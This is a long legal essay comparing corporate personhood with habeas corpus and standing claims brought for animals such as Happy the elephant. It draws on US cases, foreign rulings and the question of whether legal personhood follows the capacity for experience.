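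Two years later, the Supreme Court wrote in its opinion in *Pembina Consolidated Silver Mining Co. v. Pennsylvania* that there was "no doubt" that the word "person" included a private corporation. It described corporations as associations of individuals who do business under a particular name. The mining company still lost, and had to pay Pennsylvania a fee for keeping an office there. DiFiore cited *Pembina* to support the statement that corporations are "simply legal constructs through which human beings act". Corporations became persons under the amendment with very little argument, whereas about two dozen groups and individuals filed briefs on whether Happy was a person.

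In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that stopped companies from spending money to influence most referendums. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the Court should ask whether the law restricted speech that the First Amendment was meant to protect, rather than whether corporations "have" First Amendment rights. He reasoned that information about a referendum is useful to voters whoever pays for it. *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) extended this reasoning to candidate elections. The Court held that the government could not ban corporations from spending money on political advocacy independently of candidates, but it left in place the ban on corporate contributions to candidates.

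In Happy's case, Wilson, like Powell, set aside the question of who counts as a person and asked what the law ought to protect. But Wilson had to rely mainly on what Happy herself would lose, whereas Powell could point to human listeners who would lose something if the bank kept quiet.

The case closest to an animal free-speech claim is *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), which DiFiore also cited. A couple in Georgia earned money by exhibiting Blackie, a cat they had trained to make sounds like English words, and they objected to having to buy a business licence. In a footnote, the federal appeals court declined to consider Blackie's own right to speak, because he was not a "person" under the Bill of Rights and, in any case, could "clearly speak for himself". The footnote is weak authority, since the court was joking and the case was about licence fees.

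Courts treat religious freedom much as they treat speech. In 1993 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida city's ordinances against animal sacrifice because the city had aimed them at the religion of an incorporated church, the Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye. The Court held that the ordinances violated the church's right to exercise its religion.

*Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014) went further by protecting a business. The family that owned a chain of craft shops objected on religious grounds to providing insurance that covered certain contraceptives. The Court held that closely held companies, those with few owners, are "persons" under the federal Religious Freedom Restoration Act. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that corporations are given rights to protect the people associated with them, such as shareholders and employees. Two dissenters denied that businesses are "persons" under the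 Act, and the other two left the question open.

Corporations have won some privacy protections and been refused others. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that the Constitution protects them from unreasonable searches, but it wrote in 1950 that they can claim "no equality with individuals" in privacy. In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), AT&T tried to stop a federal agency from releasing documents about it. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold some law-enforcement records to protect "personal privacy", and AT&T argued that this covered corporations because the governing definition of "person" included them. All eight justices who took part rejected the argument, because "personal" ordinarily refers to human beings even when "person" is defined more broadly.

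Corporations have no right to refuse to incriminate themselves, as *Hale* also established. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a grand jury demanded the records of two small companies from their only shareholder, Randy Braswell, who argued that handing them over would incriminate him. The Court ruled five to four that he had to produce them because he held them as the companies' representative, though prosecutors could not tell a jury that he was the one who had produced them. If Braswell had run the same business in his own name, he could have raised the objection. Children accused of an offence also have the right against self-incrimination, as the Supreme Court held in *Gault*.

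Powell set out the general test in a footnote to *Bellotti*. Some guarantees are "purely personal", and whether a corporation can claim one depends on the "nature, history, and purpose" of that guarantee. So the Court has never treated corporate personhood as a single status that brings every right. Someone who argues that elephants should have liberty because corporations are persons still has to show that the right to liberty extends to elephants, just as a corporation has to show that the right it claims extends to corporations.

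The test gives a mixed answer for Happy, an elephant. The history of habeas corpus counts against her, since nobody had used it successfully for an animal in the United States. Its purpose helps her case, because it exists to end unlawful physical confinement, which an elephant can suffer and a company can't, at least in the usual sense. DiFiore would say the purpose is to protect *human* liberty. In that case, the answer depends on the argument about humanity rather than on the corporate cases.

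### Suits in an animal's name

A corporation can sue for breach of contract without having to show that it is the kind of entity that can sue. Courts have rejected animals' lawsuits because they did not consider animals that kind of entity, even when the suits did not involve habeas corpus.

In 1988 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, wrote that an endangered Hawaiian bird, the palila, "wings its way into federal court as a plaintiff in its own right". The court had no need to decide whether the bird could have sued alone, because the Sierra Club and other human or corporate plaintiffs had joined its case. At least two trial judges still took the statement seriously and ruled that animals could sue under the Endangered Species Act.

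That question arose again in a suit on behalf of all the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins. Their self-appointed lawyer named them the Cetacean Community and sued President George W. Bush over a naval sonar whose pulses can travel hundreds of miles underwater. He alleged that the sonar damaged their tissues and disrupted their feeding and mating. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush*, Fletcher (2004) described the earlier language about the palila as "little more than rhetorical flourishes". He divided the issue of standing, or entitlement to sue, into two parts.

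Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes. A plaintiff must have suffered an injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. Fletcher saw no reason why Article III would stop Congress from authorising a suit in an animal's name. It doesn't prevent suits in the names of corporations, trusts, ships or infants, which, like animals, can't conduct a lawsuit as a competent adult can.

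Congress must also have given the plaintiff a right to sue, and the whales lost on this requirement. The Endangered Species Act allows "any person" to sue, and defines a person to include corporations, government agencies and "any other entity" subject to American jurisdiction. The Act separately defines "fish or wildlife" to include any mammal, and Fletcher concluded that animals are "the protected rather than the protectors", even though a whale might just about be an "entity". This reading of the statute is convincing, and it means Congress could remove the obstacle by amending a definition.

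The same court had to apply *Cetacean Community* in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018). Naruto, a crested macaque in Indonesia, had apparently taken photographs of himself with an unattended camera. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals sued the camera's owner, David Slater, for infringing the monkey's copyright. The judges held that the Constitution did not bar the claim but that the Copyright Act did not authorise animals to sue. They plainly disliked the part of *Cetacean Community* that helped Naruto and suggested that the full court reconsider it.

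In *Tilikum v. Sea World* (2012), the same group had sued on behalf of five captive orcas under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. The clause provides only that slavery and involuntary servitude shall not exist, and doesn't contain the word "person", so the group argued that it didn't have to prove that orcas were persons. Judge Jeffrey Miller dismissed the case because he understood slavery to apply only to humans. The absence of the word "person" made no difference, which is some reason to doubt that animals' cases depend on how the word is defined as much as the opinions suggest.

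According to The Chronicle's *Can a Horse Sue for Damages*, lawyers for a horse named Justice sought at least $100,000 from his former owner, Gwendolyn Vercher. They alleged that she had left him to starve and freeze for months and that his injuries still needed treatment. Kim Mosiman, who ran an equine rescue organisation, filed the suit in Oregon as his guardian. In 2022, Presiding Judge Darleen Ortega held that only human beings and "legislatively-created legal entities" have the capacity to sue under the state's common law.

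Mosiman had compared her role to that of a guardian for a child. East Oregonian's *Animals lack the right to file lawsuits, Oregon Court of Appeals says* reported the court's reply that an animal "inherently lacks self-determination" and cannot express its wishes in a way the legal system would recognise. The same is true of a newborn, but a newborn injured by a negligent driver can sue through a guardian, who has to work out what is good for the child without instructions. A guardian could easily work out that an injured horse would benefit from having its vet's bills paid.

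The comparison with a child fails more clearly when it comes to damages. A baby who wins damages owns them, but a horse can't own anything, so someone would have had to hold the money in trust for Justice. Courts have dealt with harder problems, but this one suggests why a judge might hesitate to give an animal one legal capacity without the others that normally go with it.

### Statutory definitions of "person"

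In habeas corpus cases, judges have had to interpret statutes that use "person" for more than one role. In Michigan, the Nonhuman Rights Project was a "person" who could file the petition, but the chimpanzees also had to be persons, because the statute defines a "prisoner" as "the person on whose behalf the writ is issued". To decide whether they were, Ackerman turned to Blackstone, who attributed natural liberty to human beings.

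Filing a petition and being the prisoner named in it require different things, so it is less absurd than it sounds that the corporation qualified and the chimpanzees did not. The filer has to be able to hire a lawyer, verify facts and answer the court's questions, all of which a corporation's staff can do. The prisoner only has to be confined. A newborn could therefore be the prisoner but not the filer, and a corporation the reverse. The word "person" can reasonably be read differently for each role, but that does not explain why a confined chimpanzee cannot be the prisoner, and for that the court relied on Blackstone.

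The Colorado Supreme Court had a harder text to explain, because the state's habeas corpus statute does not define "person" and the general definition in state law covers corporations and other legal entities "unless the context otherwise requires". The court quoted the general definition and two dictionaries that define a person as a human being, and concluded from both that legislators meant to limit the statute to human beings. The dictionaries support that conclusion, but the general definition, taken alone, does not, because most of the things it lists are not human.

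A court needs something in the context to exclude corporations from a definition of "person" that normally includes them. In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), the US Supreme Court considered a statute that lets poor people sue without paying fees. A federal default definition of "person" also includes associations, but the Court thought that the statute's references to poverty and to a sworn statement fitted only human beings. Colorado's habeas corpus statute similarly refers to "imprisonment" and to someone "restrained of his liberty". These references are good reasons to exclude a company, but not an elephant, which can be locked up.

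The elephants' real difficulty was that the statute's list had never included them. An elephant isn't an "individual" as legislators normally use the word, and it is a "legal entity" only if some other law has made it one. The court could have relied on that alone, without discussing limiting the statute to humans.

The Colorado court instead quoted a sentence from an earlier dolphin case, which Fletcher had also quoted, about the "extraordinary step" of authorising animals to sue. The sentence contrasted animals with "people and legal entities". The court replaced "and legal entities" with an ellipsis, removing the reminder that many plaintiffs are not people. The basic point still holds, because legislators who wanted elephants to sue would surely have said so.

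A Pennsylvania court reasoned the same way, more briefly, in a case about Angeline, Savanna, Tasha, Victoria and Zuri, five elephants belonging to the Pittsburgh zoo's parent society. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, Kunselman (2026) adopted the ruling that the trial judge, Mary McGinley, had delivered from the bench. McGinley quoted a statutory definition under which "person" *includes* corporations, partnerships, trusts, foundations and natural persons. She reasoned that "natural" separates living persons from corporate ones, and used dictionaries to define a natural person as a human being. She concluded that habeas corpus "may not be extended to nonhumans".

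Colorado's definition begins with "means", whereas one that begins with "includes" usually leaves room for things it does not list. McGinley did not discuss this difference. It probably would not have changed the outcome, since every item on the list is either a human being or an organisation that humans run, and an elephant is neither. But that argument depends on what the listed things have in common, and it would be better to make it openly than to rely on a dictionary.

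Kunselman also argued, more briefly, that the elephants are chattels and that "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ." Courts that freed enslaved people had not treated ownership as enough to defeat a petition, so this claim needed more support than Kunselman gave it. The decision is non-precedential, and the court cancelled the oral argument.

### Why a corporation cannot use habeas corpus

DiFiore rejected the comparison with corporations, arguing that they are constructs through which humans act, that they bear duties in exchange for their rights, and that they cannot use habeas corpus either.

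The claim about duties is true, as the criminal cases show. Courts fine companies, and companies pay. But a company pays only because people act on its behalf, and a trustee could likewise pay an elephant's debts from a fund if a legislature allowed the elephant to have one. The difference is that a fine can influence the people who run the company, while taking money from the elephant's fund would not teach the elephant anything. The argument from duties therefore depends on corporations being a way for humans to act.

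The decisions DiFiore cited on habeas corpus include Wood (1980), in *Waste Management of Wisconsin, Inc. v. Fokakis*. A Wisconsin court had fined a waste company $4,000 for breaking a state competition law. The company wanted a federal court to rule that the trial had violated its constitutional rights. Both sides accepted that a corporation could never use federal habeas corpus, because nobody can hold it in custody. The company argued that it should therefore be allowed to challenge its conviction under a civil rights statute.

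Wood refused. A human being who had only been fined could not bring such a suit, so the company was asking for better treatment than a human would get. He described immunity from imprisonment as "one of many benefits conferred on the corporate form", along with shareholders' limited liability for the company's debts. If the law jailed shareholders for a company's crimes, he added, they could certainly seek the writ.

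Companies can also challenge a conviction through *coram nobis*, an old writ for correcting fundamental errors in a criminal case. In *United States v. Pacific Ship Repair & Fabricators, Inc* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that habeas corpus was unavailable to a corporation but that a ship-repair firm could use *coram nobis*. The firm had pleaded guilty to removing asbestos illegally, and had dismissed thirteen employees and replaced its board so that it could keep its government contracts. It then learned that the conviction automatically barred it from those contracts, which threatened three hundred jobs. The court reinstated an order that set the conviction aside. Two other companies tried the same writ in *United States v. Telink* (1994) and lost, partly because the trial court thought they had waited too long.

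DiFiore also cited *United States v. Mett* (1995), another Ninth Circuit decision, for the rule that corporations cannot be in custody. From these cases she concluded that corporations have no "liberty interests" that the writ protects. But the cases are mainly about custody, and older authority would have supported her conclusion better. In 1906 the Supreme Court wrote that the "liberty" in the Fourteenth Amendment is "the liberty of natural, not artificial persons". That rule now has exceptions, because the right to free speech binds the states only as part of this "liberty", and the bank in *Bellotti* had that right. No court, however, has given a corporation a right to bodily liberty.

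In *United States v. Allegheny Bottling Co*, the judge, Doumar (1988), sentenced a company to three years' imprisonment, which he suspended, and a million-dollar fine. A jury had convicted the firm, a Pepsi bottler, of fixing prices with its Coca-Cola rival. Doumar reasoned that "imprisonment simply means restraint". A federal marshal had said he could close and guard the plant, or let employees come and go while restricting sales, as he regularly did for the bankruptcy court. Doumar saw no reason for a corporation to be "more privileged than an individual citizen".

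On appeal, in *United States v. Harford* (1989), the Fourth Circuit called the prison sentence "a nullity", and the government conceded that it was a mistake. Doumar was right that officials can restrain a company's property, but he stretched the word "imprisonment" too far, because guarding a bottling plant stops nobody from leaving.

Corporations and elephants therefore fail to get habeas corpus for opposite reasons. A corporation is a legal person with no body to release, while Happy, an elephant kept in a zoo enclosure, did not count as a legal person. Rivera wrote in a footnote that it is "obvious" that nobody can lock up a corporation, but that this does not make corporate personhood irrelevant. If the law can recognise a person that has no body, judges can also recognise a captive animal's right to challenge its confinement.

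I think Rivera is right that the refusal of habeas corpus to corporations has no bearing on elephants. A rule that a company can't be in custody is no more relevant to Happy than a rule that a company can't marry. But DiFiore is right that no corporation has ever had the right Happy's lawyers wanted, so there is no unequal treatment on that right to complain of. This point is narrower but matters more for the petition. An advocate who says that a zoo's owner could use the writ but its elephant could not is wrong about the law, unless the owner is a human being or is filing for somebody else.

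Almost all of the contrast between corporations and animals remains outside habeas corpus. The society that kept Happy could own property, including her, sign contracts about her and defend itself in court. Happy could do none of these things, even through a representative. The society's status as a legal person defeats any argument that only a human being can be one. It does much less to support the argument that an elephant should be free, because judges have usually justified corporate rights by their value to people, whether a corporation's owners or those who hear its speech, while Happy's claim rested on her own interest in liberty. Most corporations are also created under a statute, whereas Rivera wanted judges to recognise Happy's right through the common law.

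## Whether courts may widen the class of persons

Legislatures decide how people can form a corporation, and DiFiore thought they should also decide whether an elephant can be a person. The lower appeals court that ruled against Happy had warned that animal personhood would raise "a labyrinth of questions" unsuitable for judges to resolve case by case.

There is a good general case for leaving the question to legislators, who can hear from farmers, zoos and researchers who have no part in the lawsuit. Legislators can also name the species they mean to protect, fund sanctuaries and give keepers several years to comply. A judge in a habeas corpus case can do little more than grant or refuse the request. A judge can accept this argument and still believe that elephants ought to be free, and two of the Hawaiʻi judges who ruled against Mari and Vaigai came close to that position.

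### Byrn and the fetus

DiFiore cited *Byrn v. New York City Health & Hospitals Corp.*, which her court decided in 1972, as authority for leaving the matter to legislators. New York had relaxed its abortion law two years before that decision. Robert Byrn, acting as guardian for "Infant Roe" and other fetuses due to be aborted in the city's public hospitals, asked the courts to strike down the new law. He argued that a fetus is a legal person with a constitutional right to life.

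Judge Charles Breitel's majority opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Fetal Personhood*, agreed with Byrn that a fetus is human and "unquestionably alive", but held that this did not make it a legal person. Breitel reasoned that the law need not follow nature, since it treats corporations as persons although they are not natural ones. Whether to confer personhood was "a policy question which in most instances devolves on the Legislature". He admitted that this was circular, "because it is definitional". Judge Burke, dissenting, replied that Nazi lawyers had made the same argument at Nuremberg, and that human beings have rights that no state can take away.

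*Byrn* supports DiFiore's position by showing that facts about a being do not settle its legal status. A fetus's genes did not oblige the court to recognise it as a person, and by the same reasoning, neither does an elephant's memory. But the decision also undercuts her claim that habeas corpus protects people "because they are humans", since Breitel thought the fetus was human and still did not recognise it as a legal person. DiFiore cited *Byrn* for the rule that judges should not use the writ to extend personhood beyond "living humans", but that phrase would include a fetus as Breitel described it.

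The two cases also differ because Byrn asked judges to overrule a choice that legislators had just made, while Happy's lawyers asked them to develop a remedy that judges themselves had created.

*Woods v. Lancet* (1951), an older case that Breitel mentioned, is closer to Happy's in this respect. The same court abandoned its own earlier rule and let a child sue over injuries suffered before birth. In a passage that Wilson quoted in his dissent, it said that judges abdicate their "own function" if they refuse to reconsider an unsatisfactory rule that courts created. But *Woods* gave a right to a child who had since been born, so it did not add a new kind of person.

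### Who defines the writ

DiFiore conceded that judges, rather than legislators, "ultimately define the scope" of habeas corpus at common law. New York's habeas corpus statute governs only procedure, and under an 1875 precedent the legislature cannot abolish or weaken the writ. Rivera wrote that "the common law is our bailiwick" and concluded that the size of the question was no reason to leave it to the legislature.

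Wilson gave examples of the court changing the common law without waiting for legislators. In 1881 it discarded the rule that taking somebody's dog was not larceny. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company* (1916) it let a driver sue a car's manufacturer over a defective wheel, although he had not bought the car from the manufacturer. In 2021 it decided that a grandmother could count as "immediate family" when seeking damages for emotional distress.

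After DiFiore's concession, the institutional argument can only be that the court should not have used its power to rule for Happy. DiFiore treated statutes as evidence of public values, noting that New York's cruelty law defines an animal as "every living creature except a human being". Judges may reasonably look to statutes in this way, but the definition is weak evidence about liberty because its purpose is to specify which creatures people must not torture or neglect.

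The concession that legislators cannot weaken the writ gives a better reason for caution, because they may then be unable to undo a ruling that extends it to elephants. Legislators who disliked *MacPherson* could have passed a statute on manufacturers' liability. But Rivera thought that no legislature could limit an autonomous animal's right to be free, and Wilson would have let judges find a confinement unjust even if a statute authorised it. On either view, a court's mistake would be hard for anyone else to correct, which is a reason to move slowly but not necessarily to refuse Happy a hearing.

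Colorado's judges did not face this difficulty, because they treat habeas corpus as statutory. The Colorado Supreme Court held that although the state constitution grants a right to seek the writ, statutes and court rules determine its extent. Widening the word "person" would therefore have meant rewriting the legislature's text. Courts in both Colorado and New York advised taking the matter to legislators, but this was a rule of law in Colorado, whereas in New York it was a judgment about prudence. Legislators may refuse, and some states have passed statutes that bar personhood for both animals and AI.

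### The predicted consequences

DiFiore predicted that a ruling for Happy would have "an enormous destabilizing impact on modern society". She expected a flood of petitions, which farmers, pet owners, the police, the armed forces, researchers and zoos would have to answer. In her view, the ruling would put property rights, agriculture and medical research at risk and call pet ownership and the use of service animals into question. She also argued that judges would have no clear standard for deciding which species could use the writ, who could speak for them, what made a confinement unjust or when release was feasible. She asked about dolphins and dogs, and then about cows, pigs and chickens, which people routinely keep in "conditions far more restrictive than the elephant enclosure at the Bronx Zoo".

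The predicted flood of petitions would take up courts' limited time, but a prisoner does not lose the right to a hearing because there are many other prisoners. Jaffe had rejected the warning of such a flood when she heard the case of Hercules and Leo. Wilson asked whether anyone would now think worse of the old cases that freed enslaved people and abused wives if they had led to a flood of other cases.

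The lack of a stopping point is more clearly a legal reason. Judges have to treat like cases alike, so a court that frees an elephant because it is autonomous needs a reason to refuse an equally autonomous pig. Courts apply vague standards such as "reasonable care" every day, so a vague boundary alone does not defeat a claim, but they need some idea of how to decide which animals qualify.

Disruption to farming and research again counts against widening the class. It also bears on whether courts or legislatures should decide, because people have built businesses on the existing law, and a legislature can compensate them or phase a change in. But the size of the disruption does not show that the animals have no right to liberty. The comparison with factory farms can even support the animals' claim, because it suggests that Happy's case was a mild example of a much larger problem.

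Lord Mansfield faced a similar warning in James Somerset's case in 1772. He worried aloud about freeing some 14,000 or 15,000 people at once and about what their owners would lose. He suggested that merchants who wanted the question settled apply to Parliament, but said that if the parties insisted on a judgment, he would give one whatever the consequences. He then freed Somerset.

The Colorado judges gave the consequences less weight than DiFiore did. They recognised the concerns about farming and research but, "far more importantly", found it persuasive that legislators had not mentioned animals. That approach is safer for a court because judges do not have to forecast the effects on agriculture.

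### Where the dissenters would stop

Some of the briefs against Happy went further than DiFiore, predicting the end of dairy farming and lawsuits against children with ant farms. Wilson called these scenarios "facially preposterous". Under his test, a judge would first ask what the evidence shows about the animal, and then what it shows about the animal's confinement. Happy would get a hearing because she came from a highly intelligent and social wild species and had allegedly suffered from isolation in a small space. An ant would also get a hearing if the evidence showed the same, but present knowledge does not support that claim for any ant.

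An elephant granted a hearing could still lose the case, and a ruling for one elephant would not free others. Wilson suggested that elephants living together in the San Diego Zoo's 1,800-acre safari park might well lose. He also thought that common-law courts were good at stopping principles from "reaching their logical conclusions". When his court let the grandmother claim for distress, it limited such claims to close relatives who had been in danger themselves.

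Both dissenters excluded domestic animals. Wilson argued that generations of selective breeding have suited them to living with people, and that "domestication implies confinement". Rivera wrote that dogs, cats, horses and chickens now live "at times comfortably" among humans, whereas elephants evolved apart from humans.

DiFiore called this distinction "divorced from practical reality", and she had a point. Breeding may explain why a dog is content in a house, but it does not make a pig content in a crate too narrow to turn round in. If the test is whether confinement frustrates an intelligent animal's needs, some pigs have a better case than some elephants. Separating wild from domestic species would be a practical rule, since judges could apply it fairly easily and it would protect most farms from litigation, but neither dissenter defended it on those grounds.

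Wilson drew his evidence against a flood of petitions from the history of habeas corpus. In the year after Mansfield freed Somerset, only two of the thousands of enslaved people in England gained their freedom through habeas proceedings, both by settlement. The comparison is only moderately reassuring, because the Nonhuman Rights Project exists to bring habeas cases for animals and has kept filing them despite losing every one, so a victory would surely have encouraged more. But American zoos hold only a few hundred elephants, and a court could decide petitions for them without affecting agriculture.

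### Argentina, Pakistan and Ecuador

In a footnote, Wilson cited rulings for animals in India, Argentina, Colombia and Pakistan as evidence that other countries have given animals rights. These rulings, and a later one from Ecuador, also partly test DiFiore's predictions.

In December 2014 a federal criminal appeals court in Argentina wrote that the law should recognise Sandra, an orangutan at the Buenos Aires zoo, as a subject of rights. The judges passed the case to the city's courts without granting habeas corpus, although newspapers reported that she had won it. In October 2015 Elena Liberatori, a city judge hearing a different kind of claim, also called Sandra a subject of rights, partly because Argentina's cruelty law treats animals as victims. Liberatori ordered the city to provide suitable conditions but did not order Sandra's release. Sandra reached a sanctuary in Florida in November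 2019.

The chimpanzee Cecilia did win habeas corpus. She was living alone at the zoo in Mendoza, Argentina, after her companions died. In November 2016 Judge María Alejandra Mauricio declared her a "non-human subject of rights" and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil, where she arrived in April 2017. Mauricio relied on the constitutional right to a healthy environment and on the characteristics of chimpanzees, and used habeas corpus because no other procedure fitted the case. The parties had agreed on the move before she ruled. Cecilia's case is the closest foreign precedent for Happy's, but it is a trial judge's decision from a system in which precedents bind later judges much less than in New York.

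In May 2020 Chief Justice Athar Minallah of the Islamabad High Court held that a zoo in the city could not meet the needs of Kaavan, an elephant who had been alone since his companion died in 2012, and ordered his move to a sanctuary. A public wildlife board brought the case, so the court did not have to decide whether an elephant could sue. Minallah wrote that animals have "natural rights which ought to be recognized", a passage Rivera quoted at the start of her dissent. Kaavan flew to Cambodia that November. The order also covered the zoo's other animals, and two lions died during their removal after handlers lit a fire in their enclosure.

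Estrellita was a woolly monkey who had lived for eighteen years in the home of an Ecuadorian librarian, Ana Burbano. In 2019 the authorities seized her because keeping wild animals is illegal, and she died in a zoo within weeks. Burbano, who did not know that Estrellita had died, petitioned for habeas corpus to get her back. In January 2022 Ecuador's Constitutional Court ruled that individual animals have rights under the constitution, which has recognised rights of nature since 2008. It found that both Estrellita's removal from the wild and the authorities' treatment of her had violated those rights.

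Ecuador's judges also addressed how far animal rights extend. They held that an animal's rights depend on its species and its ecological relations with others, and that people may still eat animals. They told the legislature to pass a law on animal rights. A court can therefore recognise that animals have rights and leave legislators to work out most details, although American judges, unlike Ecuador's, have no clause on the rights of nature to start from.

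### The bear whose victory lasted three weeks

Chucho, an Andean bear, had spent most of his life in a forest reserve near Manizales, Colombia. In June 2017 the regional environmental authority sent him to the zoo in Barranquilla. A lawyer, Luis Domingo Gómez Maldonado, petitioned for habeas corpus, complaining that Chucho had gone from more than 2,500 square metres to a cage of about 200. One court refused the petition, but on 26 July the civil chamber of Colombia's Supreme Court reversed that decision. According to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, the judges reasoned that animals are subjects of rights because they feel. The chamber gave the authorities thirty days to arrange a move to semi-captivity, preferably in the old reserve.

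The zoo's foundation challenged the order, and on 16 August the labour chamber of the same court annulled it. The Supreme Court of Colombia's *Habeas Corpus* (2017), a notice of that decision, states that the bear "has no capacity to be a party". The criminal chamber agreed in October.

The Constitutional Court of Colombia's *Report No. 03* (2020) announced that the court had upheld the annulment. The judges held that habeas corpus protects the freedom of human beings. Chucho was too old and too used to captivity to survive in the wild, so they saw the case as a dispute about his welfare, for which Colombian law had other procedures. They accepted that animals like him are sentient, and the full judgment, *Sentencia SU016/20* (2020), describes wild animals as individuals with a value of their own. Magistrate Diana Fajardo dissented. She thought Chucho had a right to "animal freedom", but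 that the court lacked the evidence to say whether he would be better off in the reserve, so she proposed a technical committee to find out. After the ruling, no order remained to move Chucho from the zoo in Barranquilla, where El Comercio had reported he was living during the dispute.

Wilson's 2022 footnote cites Chucho's victory of July 2017 but not its annulment. In a letter of March 2021, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2021) had told his New York court that Colombia's Constitutional Court had reversed the ruling by seven votes to two. The omission matters because the footnote lists only two successful habeas corpus petitions, Chucho's and Cecilia's, so removing Chucho's leaves just one.

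### Bull-taming in India

Wilson's example from India also turned out to be weaker than he thought, though in this case the setback came after he wrote. In jallikattu, a traditional sport in Tamil Nadu, men try to seize the hump of a bull released into an arena. The Supreme Court of India banned both jallikattu and Maharashtra's bullock-cart races in *Animal Welfare Board of India v. A. Nagaraja* (2014). Investigators had found people breaking the bulls' tails and putting irritants in their eyes. The judges held that the events violated the national cruelty statute, interpreted in light of the constitution. They wrote that animals' rights under the statute were "only statutory" but ought to become fundamental rights.

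The South First reported that protests against the ban began in Madurai district in 2017 and spread across Tamil Nadu. The legislatures of Tamil Nadu, Maharashtra and Karnataka then amended the cruelty statute to permit bull sports. Opponents argued that the word "person" in the constitution's guarantee of life and liberty includes sentient animals.

Five judges unanimously rejected that argument in *The Animal Welfare Board of India v. Union of India* (2023). They read *Nagaraja* as making only a suggestion about fundamental rights, and thought it would be "judicial adventurism" to go further. They also doubted whether catching a stray bull against its wishes could justify a writ of habeas corpus. Wilson had cited *Nagaraja* for the view that the Indian constitution's due process clause "applies to all species", but that reading is no longer reliable after the 2023 decision.

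The judges also made a version of DiFiore's argument about where to stop. If unnecessary suffering were enough to ban a sport, they asked, why should the law allow people to race horses or make bulls pull loads when trucks are available? They left such questions to legislators. They upheld the amendments because new rules required veterinary examinations and banned practices such as tail-twisting and putting chilli powder in the bulls' eyes. The sport has resumed, and the bulls have better protection on paper than they had before 2014. In *Jallikattu Tug of War*, Bharti considers the 2014 judgment superior in "content, spirit and wisdom".

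### Whether a flood followed

None of these rulings seems to have led to the upheaval that DiFiore feared, or to a flood of petitions. Argentina is one of the world's largest beef exporters, and its ranchers kept raising cattle after Cecilia left for Brazil. In Colombia, Gómez Maldonado petitioned again in 2019, for a bear cub named Remedios at a zoo in Medellín, and a judge refused.

The evidence is weak, however, because few of the rulings set a precedent that could help other animals. The order for Chucho lasted three weeks. Liberatori and Mauricio could not bind judges elsewhere in Argentina, and Kaavan's case concerned one failing zoo. By contrast, a decision by New York's highest court that autonomous animals have a right to liberty would have bound every trial judge in the state. Ecuador's ruling is the best comparison because it came from the country's highest constitutional court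 and still stands, but the judges said expressly that people could still eat animals.

Among these examples, large-scale disruption occurred only in India, and it came from the public's reaction to a ban rather than from new lawsuits. This gives some support to DiFiore's view that sweeping changes should come from legislators. But the three state legislatures could respond to *Nagaraja* because it rested on a statute they could amend. New York's legislators might not have had that option if Happy had won.

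## Whether legal personhood follows the capacity for experience

Most judges who ruled against elephants accepted that elephants have experiences, and the judges who gave rights to corporations did not suggest that corporations have any. These cases could still be exceptions to a general rule that legal personhood follows the capacity for experience. To check, it helps to define what "follows" means here.

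### Two tests for a legal category

A legal category follows a fact if it varies with the fact and officials revise the category when the evidence about the fact changes. Without such revisions, the match could be a coincidence.

The American list of endangered species does fairly well on both tests. The Endangered Species Act requires officials to decide which species to list based solely on the best scientific and commercial data available. In 2007 the government took the bald eagle off the list because its numbers had recovered. Officials make mistakes and politicians interfere, but arguments about whether a species belongs on the list are mostly about how the species is doing.

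The table applies the first test to legal personhood.

| | Legal person | Not a legal person |
|---|---|---|
| **Has experiences** | Human adult | Elephant; enslaved person under past law |
| **Has no experiences** | Corporation; permanently unconscious patient | Stone; fetus, at least early in pregnancy |

Some of these entries are simplifications. Visa Kurki, a legal theorist at the University of Helsinki, points out in *Legal Personhood* that American law treated enslaved people as nonpersons for most purposes but as persons when it punished them for crimes. Enslaved people could also appeal criminal convictions.

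A patient in a permanent vegetative state wakes and sleeps but, as far as doctors can tell, is aware of nothing. The patient remains a legal person until death. In most American states, death means the permanent end of either circulation and breathing or all brain function, including in the brainstem. In 1981 a presidential commission considered and rejected a definition based on the permanent loss of consciousness.

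Most researchers doubt that a fetus can have experiences before about 24 weeks, although some put the threshold earlier. Whether it can have them in the last months of pregnancy is an open question.

If personhood followed experience, every entry would be in the top left or bottom right of the table. Four of the seven are not, though that proportion means little by itself because these are hard cases rather than a random sample. Among living human beings, personhood and experience coincide almost perfectly today. Beyond humans, the two diverge. People kill tens of billions of farm animals a year that can probably feel but are not legal persons, and Britain alone has more than five million registered companies, all of them legal persons with no capacity for experience.

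Following one individual through time is a better test. A court or statute that freed an enslaved woman changed her legal status but not her capacity for experience. A patient who permanently loses consciousness, and with it the capacity for experience, keeps their legal status. A child becomes a natural person at birth, but the legal theorist Gray observed that a child has as much real will five minutes before birth as five minutes after, "that is, none at all".

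Birth may affect the capacity for experience more than the capacity for will. The physiologist David Mellor and colleagues argued in 2005 that chemicals in the womb keep a fetus asleep until birth. If they are right, legal personhood begins when experience does, but lawyers chose birth as the starting point centuries before anyone had the evidence.

### Whether evidence changes anyone's status

Happy's case is a good example for the second test because the courts accepted so much of the evidence. Justice Tuitt, the trial judge in the Bronx, called her "an intelligent, autonomous being" and found the arguments for moving her "extremely persuasive", but dismissed the petition because precedent bound her. DiFiore then held that an animal's mental capacities do not decide who can use the writ, so no discovery about elephants' minds could have made Happy a legal person.

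In 2006, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a woman diagnosed as vegetative to imagine playing tennis, and her brain scan looked like those of healthy volunteers doing the same. A 2024 study led by Yelena Bodien found similar signs in about a quarter of 241 patients who made no visible response to commands. These findings matter for pain relief and for decisions about ending treatment, but they did not affect anyone's legal personhood, because all the patients were legal persons whether or not they had hidden awareness.

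Slavery did not end because anybody discovered that enslaved people could suffer. Slaveholders knew it, and relied on it whenever they used a whip.

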